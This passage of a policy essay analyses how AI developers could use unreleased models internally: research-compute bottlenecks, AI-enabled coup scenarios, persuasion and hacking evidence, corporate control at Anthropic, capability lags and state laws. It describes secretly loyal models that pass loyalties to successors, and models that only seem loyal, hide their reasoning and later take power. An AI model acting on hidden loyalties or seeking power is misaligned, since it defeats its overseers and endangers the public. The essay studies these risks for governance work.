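Neither estimate deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the authors had no direct figures for research computing. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments per company constant, and they warn that the second estimate in particular could be "badly wrong." The first has better data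 behind it, but accounting for the size of training runs changed the answer completely, which shouldn't have happened if the first estimate were right.

The second version also assumes that AI is no better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests. If a researcher can predict the result of a frontier run from a run one-thousandth its size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments more efficiently than human experts did, which suggests that AI may relax this limit somewhat.

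Newer work has mostly refined the theory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. The distinction matters because AI labor uses chip time, so a developer with a fixed number of chips can't have unlimited labor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that a shortage of computing for experiments could hold back progress but leaves this constraint out of its model.

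Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies a simple version of the production function to Anthropic, in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. This form assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and a sensible company gives them proportionally more computing. The productivity gain then accounts for 55 percent of the resulting acceleration and the extra computing for 45 percent. METR attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Under this split, 44 of those percentage points come from AI itself and 36 from the extra computing.

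METR's report is consistent with this because it ruled out growth only in training compute, not in research compute, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute." METR still expected no serious bottleneck there in the coming year. Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic can devote more chips to research, which depends on its suppliers or customers giving them up.

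The 55–45 split assumes that each additional chip costs the same as the last. If the cost climbs steeply, the company adds less computing and AI's share of the credit grows. Tadepalli calculates that this share would reach the full 80 percent only if the cost of extra computing rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of computing. Independent suppliers could push up the cost in this way during a shortage, but they would also be charging the developer's rivals more. Tadepalli concludes that the result supports regulating research computing, which would apply to a developer no matter who owned its data centers.

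If suppliers kept a developer's fleet of chips from growing, the developer might also gain less from its new algorithms. Some algorithms help only a little in small training runs and much more in large ones, so part of their measured benefit comes from growth in computing after their discovery. Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. A company trains a new model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its old methods would have needed 10^26 to do as well, a gain of about 3.3 times. If the company tests the new methods at the previous year's smaller scale instead, the gain is 2.5 times. Davidson thinks the real difference is probably small, because companies measure their progress every few months and training runs don't grow much in that time.

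### Kaplan's figures for Anthropic

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

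The two statements are consistent if most computing goes into finding the algorithms and serving customers, and relatively little into the final training run. A rough calculation supports this. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak, Colossus 1 could complete 10^26 operations in about ten days. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost around $140 million, less than 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter.

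A supplier that refused to host the final training run would therefore accomplish little, because the developer could fit the run into computing it already rents. To slow the research, suppliers would have to limit the experiments, which are spread over many smaller jobs and are much harder to distinguish from the developer's other work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks progress may speed up further as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

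The pseudonymous backslashN sees this as bad news for international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large clusters of chips, since smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough for dangerous models (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A few large cloud providers trying to restrain a developer would face the same problem. But Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" Claude models may not include the biggest. Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10^26 operations, and those are the models whose private use matters most.

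## Using unreleased models for strategy, influence and control

Besides research, a developer can use the chips it takes away from customers to run a model that plans an acquisition, drafts arguments for a lobbyist or looks for flaws in a competitor's software. These are still internal uses, but they affect people outside the company much more directly than research does.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is the fullest account of where this could lead. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. They consider AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They acknowledged in April 2025 that no model was close to that level.

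### Loyalty and access

Anyone who wants to seize power needs helpers, who may not cooperate. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials may leak an illegal order to the press. Forethought believes this reluctance has been a crucial check on power throughout history and identifies three ways AI could weaken it.

An AI workforce with what Forethought calls singular loyalty openly obeys one leader or a small group. A president might insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, for example, and the robots might then carry out illegal orders too. A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while working for someone else. An executive could have the company's AI researchers build such a loyalty into the next model. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army could eventually buy one of them. Exclusive access means only a few people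 can use the most capable models, so nobody else can match their plans, propaganda or cyberattacks.

AI with open or secret loyalties is most dangerous once a government or army has adopted it. The risk from exclusive access doesn't depend on adoption, so it is the most relevant one for a model that never leaves its developer. A company can gain exclusive access by getting far ahead of its competitors, and someone within a company can gain it over their colleagues. Forethought thinks a chief executive could demand unmonitored use of the best model, arguing that this would raise productivity or reduce legal liability.

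In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says it is "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough without loyal AI in the army, even for a head of state. A head of state would probably use the model mainly for advice on getting loyal systems into the armed forces. A coup by a company is even more speculative, because there are few precedents. In the best-known one, an American fruit company arranged a military coup in a much poorer country.

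Davidson gives two reasons why the manufacturers of American fighter planes have never tried to take over the United States. The planes need pilots, who are trained by the military and committed to the law, and several manufacturers would have to conspire. Fully autonomous weapons would remove the need for pilots, and a single dominant AI developer would not have to conspire with others. But the American armed forces still rely on human soldiers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have frontier models.

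### Business strategy and lobbying

The most ordinary use of a private model is to make money. Executives could use it to help decide which companies to buy, what to charge and when to launch a product. The earlier product launches that Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of Codex, announced are some evidence that exclusive use benefits the developer commercially.

Forethought describes how a company might extend such a lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotaging them. In its most extreme business scenario, a company automates its own workforce, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots. Nearly every step depends on outsiders. Investors have to provide the money, owners have to agree to sell, and competition authorities can block a large merger. The company can't profit from a model's advice until it makes a deal with somebody, and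 by then its competitors can usually see what it is doing.

The scenario also needs enormous computing power. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level model, each working five times as many hours as a person, equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. This assumes that AI will by then need no more computing than a human brain does. The company would also have to buy or rent the chips, so a separately owned supplier could still obstruct it at this point.

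The quality of the advice is uncertain. Davidson expects strategic planning to improve later than coding and mathematics, because a political plan may take years to succeed or fail and nobody can repeat the events to find out why. Developers could train models in simulated politics, but the lessons might not carry over to real politics.

Few tests directly measure strategic planning. The research tests by Epoch AI and by Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that models do better when the goal is measurable, so a private model may be more useful for setting prices, where results arrive within days, than for choosing political allies. Business and politics also involve opponents who change their plans in response, which neither test included.

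To lobby, a company could have an unreleased model read every pending bill, look for loopholes and write a different argument for each legislator. The company would still need access to lawmakers to win votes, and probably money for campaigns, while its opponents could use released models that are only a few months behind. Because lobbying is legal, it is hard to tell legitimate use from the early stages of something worse. Forethought notes that a pattern of misuse may become apparent only over many sessions.

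### Persuading voters

The evidence on persuasion is much better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 19,145 participants. In the first, run in August 2025, four models argued either that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition or that the federal minimum wage should not rise to $15. A typical conversation had seven turns, in which the participant wrote 68 words and the chatbot wrote 614. Other participants watched a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds, and a control group saw nothing political.

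The table shows how far each approach raised the share of participants who took its side, in percentage points, compared with the control group.

| | In-state tuition | Against a $15 minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Video by a human advocate | 13.5 | 5.9 |
| Average of the four models | 20.3 | 13.6 |
| Most persuasive model (Claude Sonnet 4) | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Least persuasive model (Grok 4; GPT-4.1) | 18.8 | 11.7 |

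(A technical fault kept the minimum-wage video from playing, so that figure comes from an earlier experiment, which the researchers adjusted to match the new participants.)

The least persuasive of these commercially available models beat the video by more than 5 points on each issue, while the best model beat the worst by only about 4. A campaign using any of them would therefore have had most of the advantage of one using the best. These results suggest that a modest lead in capability gives little advantage when opponents also have chatbots. A larger lead could matter more. An earlier study in a similar setting, using the older Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

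The experiment probably overstates what a chatbot could do in a real campaign. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the conversation, and some of the change may have faded within days. Participants had also signed up for a survey, but most voters have no reason to spend several minutes arguing with a political chatbot.

Someone with a private model would therefore need a way to reach voters. The easiest is a product voters already use, so a secret plan would still depend on something the company has released. Chen and colleagues warn that people increasingly rely on AI systems for political information, and that whoever controls those systems could exploit this reliance. A developer with a popular chatbot would be unusually well placed to do so, because it could use the private model to decide how the public one answers users. It would also risk discovery, since millions of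 users could compare the answers.

The developer would also have to experiment on people to learn what works. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight prompting strategies and found that telling a model to use information worked best, beating a plain request to persuade by 2.26 points. When Chen and colleagues reused that instruction, it helped Claude Sonnet 4 slightly but cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 points. A developer therefore can't assume a technique will carry over to its newest model. Refusals were not an obstacle in the August experiment, where every chatbot argued the side it was assigned.

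### Hacking and weapons

Cyberattacks are the clearest example of a dangerous ability that AI models already have. In December the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's models on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

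AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Ordinary customers can't do that, but the developer can, so it can keep exclusive access to these abilities even after it releases the models.

The simulated network had no active defenders, whereas real victims can disconnect their machines, restore their data and call the police. A developer that broke into a competitor's systems could learn secrets or delay its research, but the developer and its staff would risk prosecution. Taking control of a country by hacking would require much more. Forethought describes an army that already relies on autonomous weapons, many with the same flaws, so that an attacker could disable some and command the rest. It accepted that the military systems of 2025 were not autonomous or widespread enough for this.

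Rivals would also have to be well behind. Soon after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on hacking in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the gap has since narrowed, but cautions that these models may not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Until they do, using a model that capable would require a frontier developer's permission.

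Keeping a strong hacking model off the market is still a reasonable safety measure, since it gives defenders time to repair their software, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing was meant to do. Forethought also expects developers to withhold hacking and weapons capabilities for safety reasons. But a developer that decides who may use such a model for defense gains influence over the companies and governments that want access. The case for withholding general strategic advice is weaker, because it is less directly dangerous and many people could use it to check one another.

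A model can help design weapons, but somebody has to make them. Building an army has always been slow and visible because it takes many workers, suppliers and test sites. Forethought argues that AI could design weapons within months, and that robots could then make them without human workers who might reveal the work. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 an hour if companies made them in large numbers. But those robots can't yet do most of a factory worker's job. Davidson also concedes that a coup based on secret automated factories relies on the "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligence.

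A successful coup may not need a large force. On AXRP, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains coups in terms of soldiers' expectations about who will win. Soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so a minority can prevail if it captures the radio stations, announces victory and meets no visible resistance. Davidson thinks controlling 10 percent of an automated army could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing.

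A coup is easier for a general or a president, whose claim to be in charge is believable. A technology executive making the same claim would probably have much more trouble convincing the army. Staying in power is also difficult. In Ghana, widespread discontent led a military government to return power to civilians, because it needed the rest of society to cooperate. An executive could avoid that problem only with AI capable of running much of the country's economy and government.

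### Power that grows unseen

The Apollo Research report by Stix and colleagues focuses on an earlier stage, in which power builds up inside a company before anyone tries to use it against the state. If AI improves mainly through better software, the developer doesn't need the huge new data centers that would alert outsiders. Its AI workforce could also make decisions faster than a regulator can investigate them, and striking would give employees no leverage once the company no longer needed their labor.

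In one scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model. The group might plan from the start to gain power, or it might start with ordinary company business and gradually turn to its own aims. In conventional corporate abuses, executives need subordinates to carry out their plans, and those subordinates leave a record in emails and documents. This group could instead give most of that work to the model, including writing propaganda and identifying opponents' psychological weaknesses.

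Power could also shift to the company without anyone plotting to seize it. A government that relied on one company's AI for intelligence analysis and military decisions might gradually lose the ability to refuse the company anything.

The claim about secrecy is the best supported. Cloud suppliers can see little, and METR needed private information to correct Anthropic's public risk report. The executive's scheme is hypothetical, and the claim that an AI-run company could beat human competitors in almost any industry has so far been argued but not demonstrated.

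Governments also have more power over developers than the scenario suggests. By June 2026, Anthropic was in an unresolved dispute with the Pentagon, and President Trump was considering an order that could require developers to share new models with regulators before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Such an order might not cover a model that the developer never planned to release. The US government has also used export controls against Anthropic's Fable.

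The dispute went to court, and in August a federal judge ruled that the Department of War (the Pentagon) had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic with a supply-chain designation, according to a timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic had some of the world's most capable models but still relied on a judge to protect it from the government. This is fairly good evidence that no developer had a decisive advantage in the summer of 2026.

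Forethought points out that a president or military leader could also demand exclusive access to a developer's private model on national security grounds. Such a leader would be much better placed than an executive to stage a coup with the model's help, because they already have the authority and armed forces that an executive lacks.

### Who commands the models

For now, a developer's employees are a considerable check on its leaders. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Employees can also talk to the press, as some did for the Axios report on withholding models. But their power depends on how much the company needs them, and automating research reduces that need. A project may also involve so few people that no one outside it knows anything to report.

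The models themselves might be another obstacle, because an executive who knew that internal models sometimes hide their reasoning would take a large risk by trusting one with a conspiracy. Davidson answers that the model might only seem loyal, so the executive would go ahead and the model could later take power for itself.

Control depends on a company's directors and shareholders as well as its staff. Anthropic disclosed its unusually complicated arrangements when it filed to go public in October. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock. One class is a single share held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and one of the five trustee seats was empty at the time of the filing.

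The seven co-founders jointly own a holding company that has another special share, with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. Four founders can decide how to cast its votes. If there is no majority among the founders, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares. The special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Neither special share entitles its holder to profits.

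The trust is the main formal check on the founders, but its strength is hard to judge. The agreement governing it isn't public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post from shortly before the filing. At the time, the trust could fill four of the seven board seats but had left one empty, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the vacancy.

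These rules determine who can choose Anthropic's leaders, but not who may use an unreleased model without safeguards, or for what purpose. Executives and their staff make those decisions every day, and directors can intervene only if they find out. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both had held seats that the trust fills, which gives them some independence from the founders. But they would still depend on the company to tell them what its models were doing.

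The founders' votes protect Anthropic from shareholders who might want it to release a model before it is safe, but they would protect the founders just as well from shareholders' objections to how they use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has super-voting shares too. Control is more concentrated at Meta because it has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust. Zuckerberg is in charge of Meta's models and also has the most say over the directors who are supposed to supervise their use.

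Structural separation would do little about any of this. Meta doesn't rent out computing as Amazon does, and Zuckerberg's votes don't come from a chip or cloud company. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, but Lichtenberg reports that those shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. If Congress forced both companies to sell their shares to unaffiliated buyers, the shares would become ordinary voting stock, but all the ordinary stock together would still have at most 49.9 percent of the vote.

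## When a lead in AI research becomes decisive

Controlling a company does not give its founders control over anyone outside it. To gain that control, they would need to keep their models well ahead of everyone else's, and rivals that automate their own research will also speed up. Whether a lead becomes decisive depends on how many months it lasts and what the developer can finish in that time.

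### A fixed lag and a growing gap

Suppose two developers follow the same path, and each one's speed depends only on the level its own models have reached. Both then need the same time to get from any level to the next, so a follower that starts three months behind reaches every level three months after the leader, however fast the two are moving. If *x*(*t*) is the leader's level at time *t* and *τ* is the lag, the follower's level is *x*(*t* − *τ*).

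The capability gap is then what the leader gained in the last three months. At 1 unit a year, that is about 0.25 units. At 4 units a year, it is about 1 unit, or slightly less if the leader was still speeding up during those months. The lead is still three months, but the gap is about four times as large.

The research feedback loop fits this description as long as both developers have the same number of chips. In the earlier example with *r* = 1.2, software efficiency doubled in the first three months, and each further doubling took 0.89 times as long as the one before. With a three-month lag, the leader's software is twice as efficient as the follower's when the leader finishes its first doubling, and about six times as efficient when it finishes its tenth. With *r* = 0.7, progress slows, and the advantage after ten doublings is only about 5 percent. The loop alone doesn't change the three-month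 lead, but the efficiency advantage from that lead grows over time when *r* = 1.2 and shrinks when *r* = 0.7.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a real example, based on METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models can complete successfully half the time. On this measure, open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The closed models' task length has doubled every 5.5 months, so the lag is 0.8 of a doubling, and closed models can handle tasks 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long. If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks about three times as long.

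The lag may change, though. Mozilla also finds that the open-weight models' task length doubles every 3.9 months, so they have been catching up.

### What lengthens or shortens the lag

The lag changes when a developer's speed depends on something besides its own level. Over any stretch of progress, the lag grows by the extra time the follower needs. If the leader covers the stretch in 12 months and the follower takes 15, a three-month lag becomes six months. If the follower needs only 10 months because it can copy the leader, the same three-month lag shrinks to one month.

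Computing power is the most obvious reason for a follower to be slower. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The Chinese developer Moonshot ran short of computing power in July and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, which would help its customers by letting other organizations run the model on their own machines, but would not give Moonshot's researchers more chips.

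A leader can also keep its methods secret or hire away the people who might reproduce them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers might also pull ahead by using reinforcement learning directly on user feedback. A developer gives up this advantage for any model it does not release.

But rivals are good at copying. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which one company makes an advance and sells the result, and the others then work out how it was done. Open-weight models needed more than a year to match GPT-3.5 Turbo. They matched o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in 8.5 months and passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. The researchers conclude from this that the catch-up time halves with each generation of models.

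Three generations are weak evidence of a trend, and the researchers chose the benchmarks partly by taste. They also measured only the time taken to match the first model of each generation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* doesn't show the same decline in its running averages, which put the lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Followers may be getting faster at copying each advance while leaders make the next one sooner.

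Distillation is probably the easiest way to copy a stronger model. A rival can train on thousands of the model's worked solutions without discovering how the model learned to produce them. But the rival needs access to those solutions, which developers can restrict by closing suspicious accounts or hiding the model's written reasoning. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

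If only a developer's employees can use a model, outsiders can't distill it or use it for their own research. Losing the research use may be the larger loss. Suppose a rival's own models are six months behind the leader's private model, and the leader's newest public model is two months behind it. As long as the rival can buy the public model, its researchers have tools that are two months behind the leader's. If the leader stops selling that model, or blocks its use for AI research, they have to rely on their own models, which are six months behind. Withholding a model can therefore cause a steady lag to grow.

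Other kinds of knowledge leave a company even if its models don't. Researchers publish papers, and those who change employers know which ideas worked and which didn't. Even announcing what a private model has done helps rivals, because it shows them that the goal is reachable. Thieves could take much more. But Cloutier and colleagues timed only cases involving models on sale, so their results are poor evidence of how quickly rivals would match a model they had never used.

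### Measured lags

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model.

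Hacking tests show a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's October estimate for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. UK AISI had found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but only as well as one from November 2025 on longer attacks. In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluated the general ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model.

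| Model | Ability | Source | Lag behind the best released closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | General | Raschka, December 2026 | 177 days |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | UK AISI, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | CAISI, April 2026 | About 8 months |

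The measured size of a lead depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months when the questions are public, but by 8 to 10 months when they are private. Developers can train on public questions, or on close imitations of them, which makes a follower look closer than it is. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

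Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, so Raschka's three months is also the most recent estimate of China's lag behind the United States. The true lag could be shorter if a closed Chinese model is better. Older estimates are longer. Epoch AI used data ending in late 2025 to calculate an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual belief in a lag of six to eight months. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

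For a developer that wants to overpower everyone else, the nearest rival matters more than the best open-weight model, and that rival is usually another American company. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index in late October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had just tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which was less than eight weeks old. Anthropic took the record with Fable 5.2 in November. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a new model every 51 days on average in the current generation, compared with every 213 days in the first.

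All of these figures compare released models, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag between two companies' private models is the lag between their releases, plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower did. If both held their models back equally long, the private and public lags are the same. But if Anthropic's staff had a model as good as Fable 5.1 three months before customers did, and Moonshot's staff had Kimi K3.1 Pro one month before its release, the public lag of about two months would mean a private lag of about four.

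If a leader stopped releasing models, public data would show its lead shrinking while it was actually growing. Its rivals would soon match its last product, and anyone who looked only at released models would conclude that the rivals had caught up.

### What a leader could finish in time

A lead is decisive only if the developer can use it to do something that nobody can stop or reverse. Let *L* be the lag, *A* the time the developer needs to put itself beyond challenge, and *D* the time others need to mount an effective response once they have comparable models. The developer succeeds if

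*A* < *L* + *D*

If others were three months behind and took one month to respond, the leader would have four months. It would have less time if they could respond with weaker models or without any. A government that knows something is happening, for example, doesn't need a frontier model to send the police or cut off the electricity.

*D* can be long even when the defenders know exactly what to do. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Those users remained exposed until they received the update. The test also shows how capable a model can be when it is half a year behind, which should worry a leader that expects its rivals to be helpless.

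*A* depends on how much of the plan consists of thinking. Forethought expects advanced AI to do between a month's and a year's worth of human thinking in a day. A three-month lead would then equal 7.5 to 90 years of human thinking, which could transform anything that consists only of ideas or code. Mathematics is the best example so far, since proofs don't require physical production.

Most plans for gaining power also include steps that faster thinking can't shorten. For example, a weapon might ordinarily take 24 months, with 18 for design and 6 for building and testing. If AI does the design 30 times as fast, the design takes about 18 days, but the project still takes 6.6 months. Instant design would save less than three weeks more. If the developer had four months to act, it would fail unless it also sped up the building and testing, or started them before anyone knew what they were for.

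Testing is hard to skip because a plan that works in simulation may fail against a real army or market. A failed attempt would also show everyone else what the developer was trying to do. Elections, court cases and months of government procurement add further delays. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the belief that superintelligence will arrive soon from the belief that it will transform the world soon afterwards, and notes that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Someone can accept the first belief and still doubt that any company could transform a country within months.

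One way around these delays is for a developer to use its lead to extend it. If it used a three-month lead to slow its rivals by another three months, through sabotage or by buying up scarce chips, it would still be three months ahead. Each repetition would give someone another chance to notice, but the developer wouldn't have to gain a decisive advantage within the first three months.

Another way is to prepare in advance. If a government already runs its army or ministries on a developer's models, it has itself done the slow work of putting them in place, and a secret loyalty in those models could take effect in a day. Here *D* might be very long, because nobody would know where to look. Forethought thinks that if a coup succeeded in the country with the most advanced AI, its leaders might eventually control the rest of the world too, and could stay in power indefinitely. This is the strongest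 version of an irreversible lead, but it requires the state to use the models widely, which would mean the company was no longer purely private.

A developer might lose its lead before it could use it. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, an interview in which Christiano speaks as a private citizen, discusses the fear that China could steal a superintelligence partway through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself extremely fast. A thief who took only the weights would fall behind again as the original developer improved the model, but one who also took the methods could keep making the same improvements.

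Christiano wants security because a theft would make it too risky for the developer to slow down if its models went wrong. A lead of a few months is dangerous when held by someone who wants power, but it also gives a careful developer time to stop and check its models.

### Erdil, Kokotajlo and the value of three months

The value of a short lead depends mostly on how fast AI research will go. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together two people who disagree about this. Ege Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo is part of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*.

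Erdil is doubtful about a software-only singularity, in which the research feedback loop runs on a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. The loop would have to continue through many tenfold improvements before fading, and might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence in this scenario and gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

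Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. As a result, he expects current weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data models need to learn, would disappear fairly quickly.

A three-month lag illustrates the disagreement. At the doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, three months of progress equals about six months at the old rate. A follower that far behind has a worse product but is still a serious competitor, and it could probably help a government understand and resist whatever the leader was doing. If the leader made ten years of progress in six months, the same lag would equal five years at the old rate. Five years before December 2026, ChatGPT did not exist. A follower with models from that time could not check the leader's work, let alone resist it.

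Physical limits matter in both forecasts. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that do simple jobs, like folding laundry, at about human speed. That would be quick progress, but far short of factories that can equip an army without workers. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in the same year, and would presumably answer that it could solve the remaining problems in robotics. Christiano adds that a system trained entirely inside a data center might still have abilities that people could hardly compete with. Nobody has observed such a system, so the argument depends on how far skill at research, code and persuasion can substitute for experience of the physical world.

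A high chance of rapid progress doesn't imply an equally high chance that a company ends up in charge, because the company may lose control of its AI. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, but that figure includes AI that its makers can't control. Kokotajlo's main prediction is that misaligned AI will be running things within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. In that case, the developer would have built a decisive advantage and lost it.

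Erdil and Kokotajlo agree on more than Patel had expected. Neither thinks their probabilities differ very much, and both say that even the lower one calls for a serious plan. They also agree that if such a plan needs a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonizing China.

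## Rules that apply to models used only inside a company

A rule that starts to apply when a company releases a model may come too late to affect a three-month lead, however much that lead is worth. At the beginning of 2025, many developers' safety policies still concentrated on tests before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that testing before release suits products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, whereas a model can do harm before anyone buys it.

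Several laws now cover internal use to some extent. They mostly require a company to assess certain risks and report them to an official. None limits how much AI research a private model may do, and most proposals for such a limit date from late November and early December 2026.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Their main duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish the usual transparency report about a model it uses only internally.

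Kwon and Casper compared the two texts and found that other clauses apply to private models. A large developer's published safety framework must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. The company must review its assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" internally. Incident reports must state whether internal use played a part. Every three months, the company also sends the state a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments. In New York, the summary will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

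The two laws differ mostly in how officials get information. New York will require large developers to register every two years, so officials will know which companies to watch. California has no register. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days. But California protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a problem, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel for them. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

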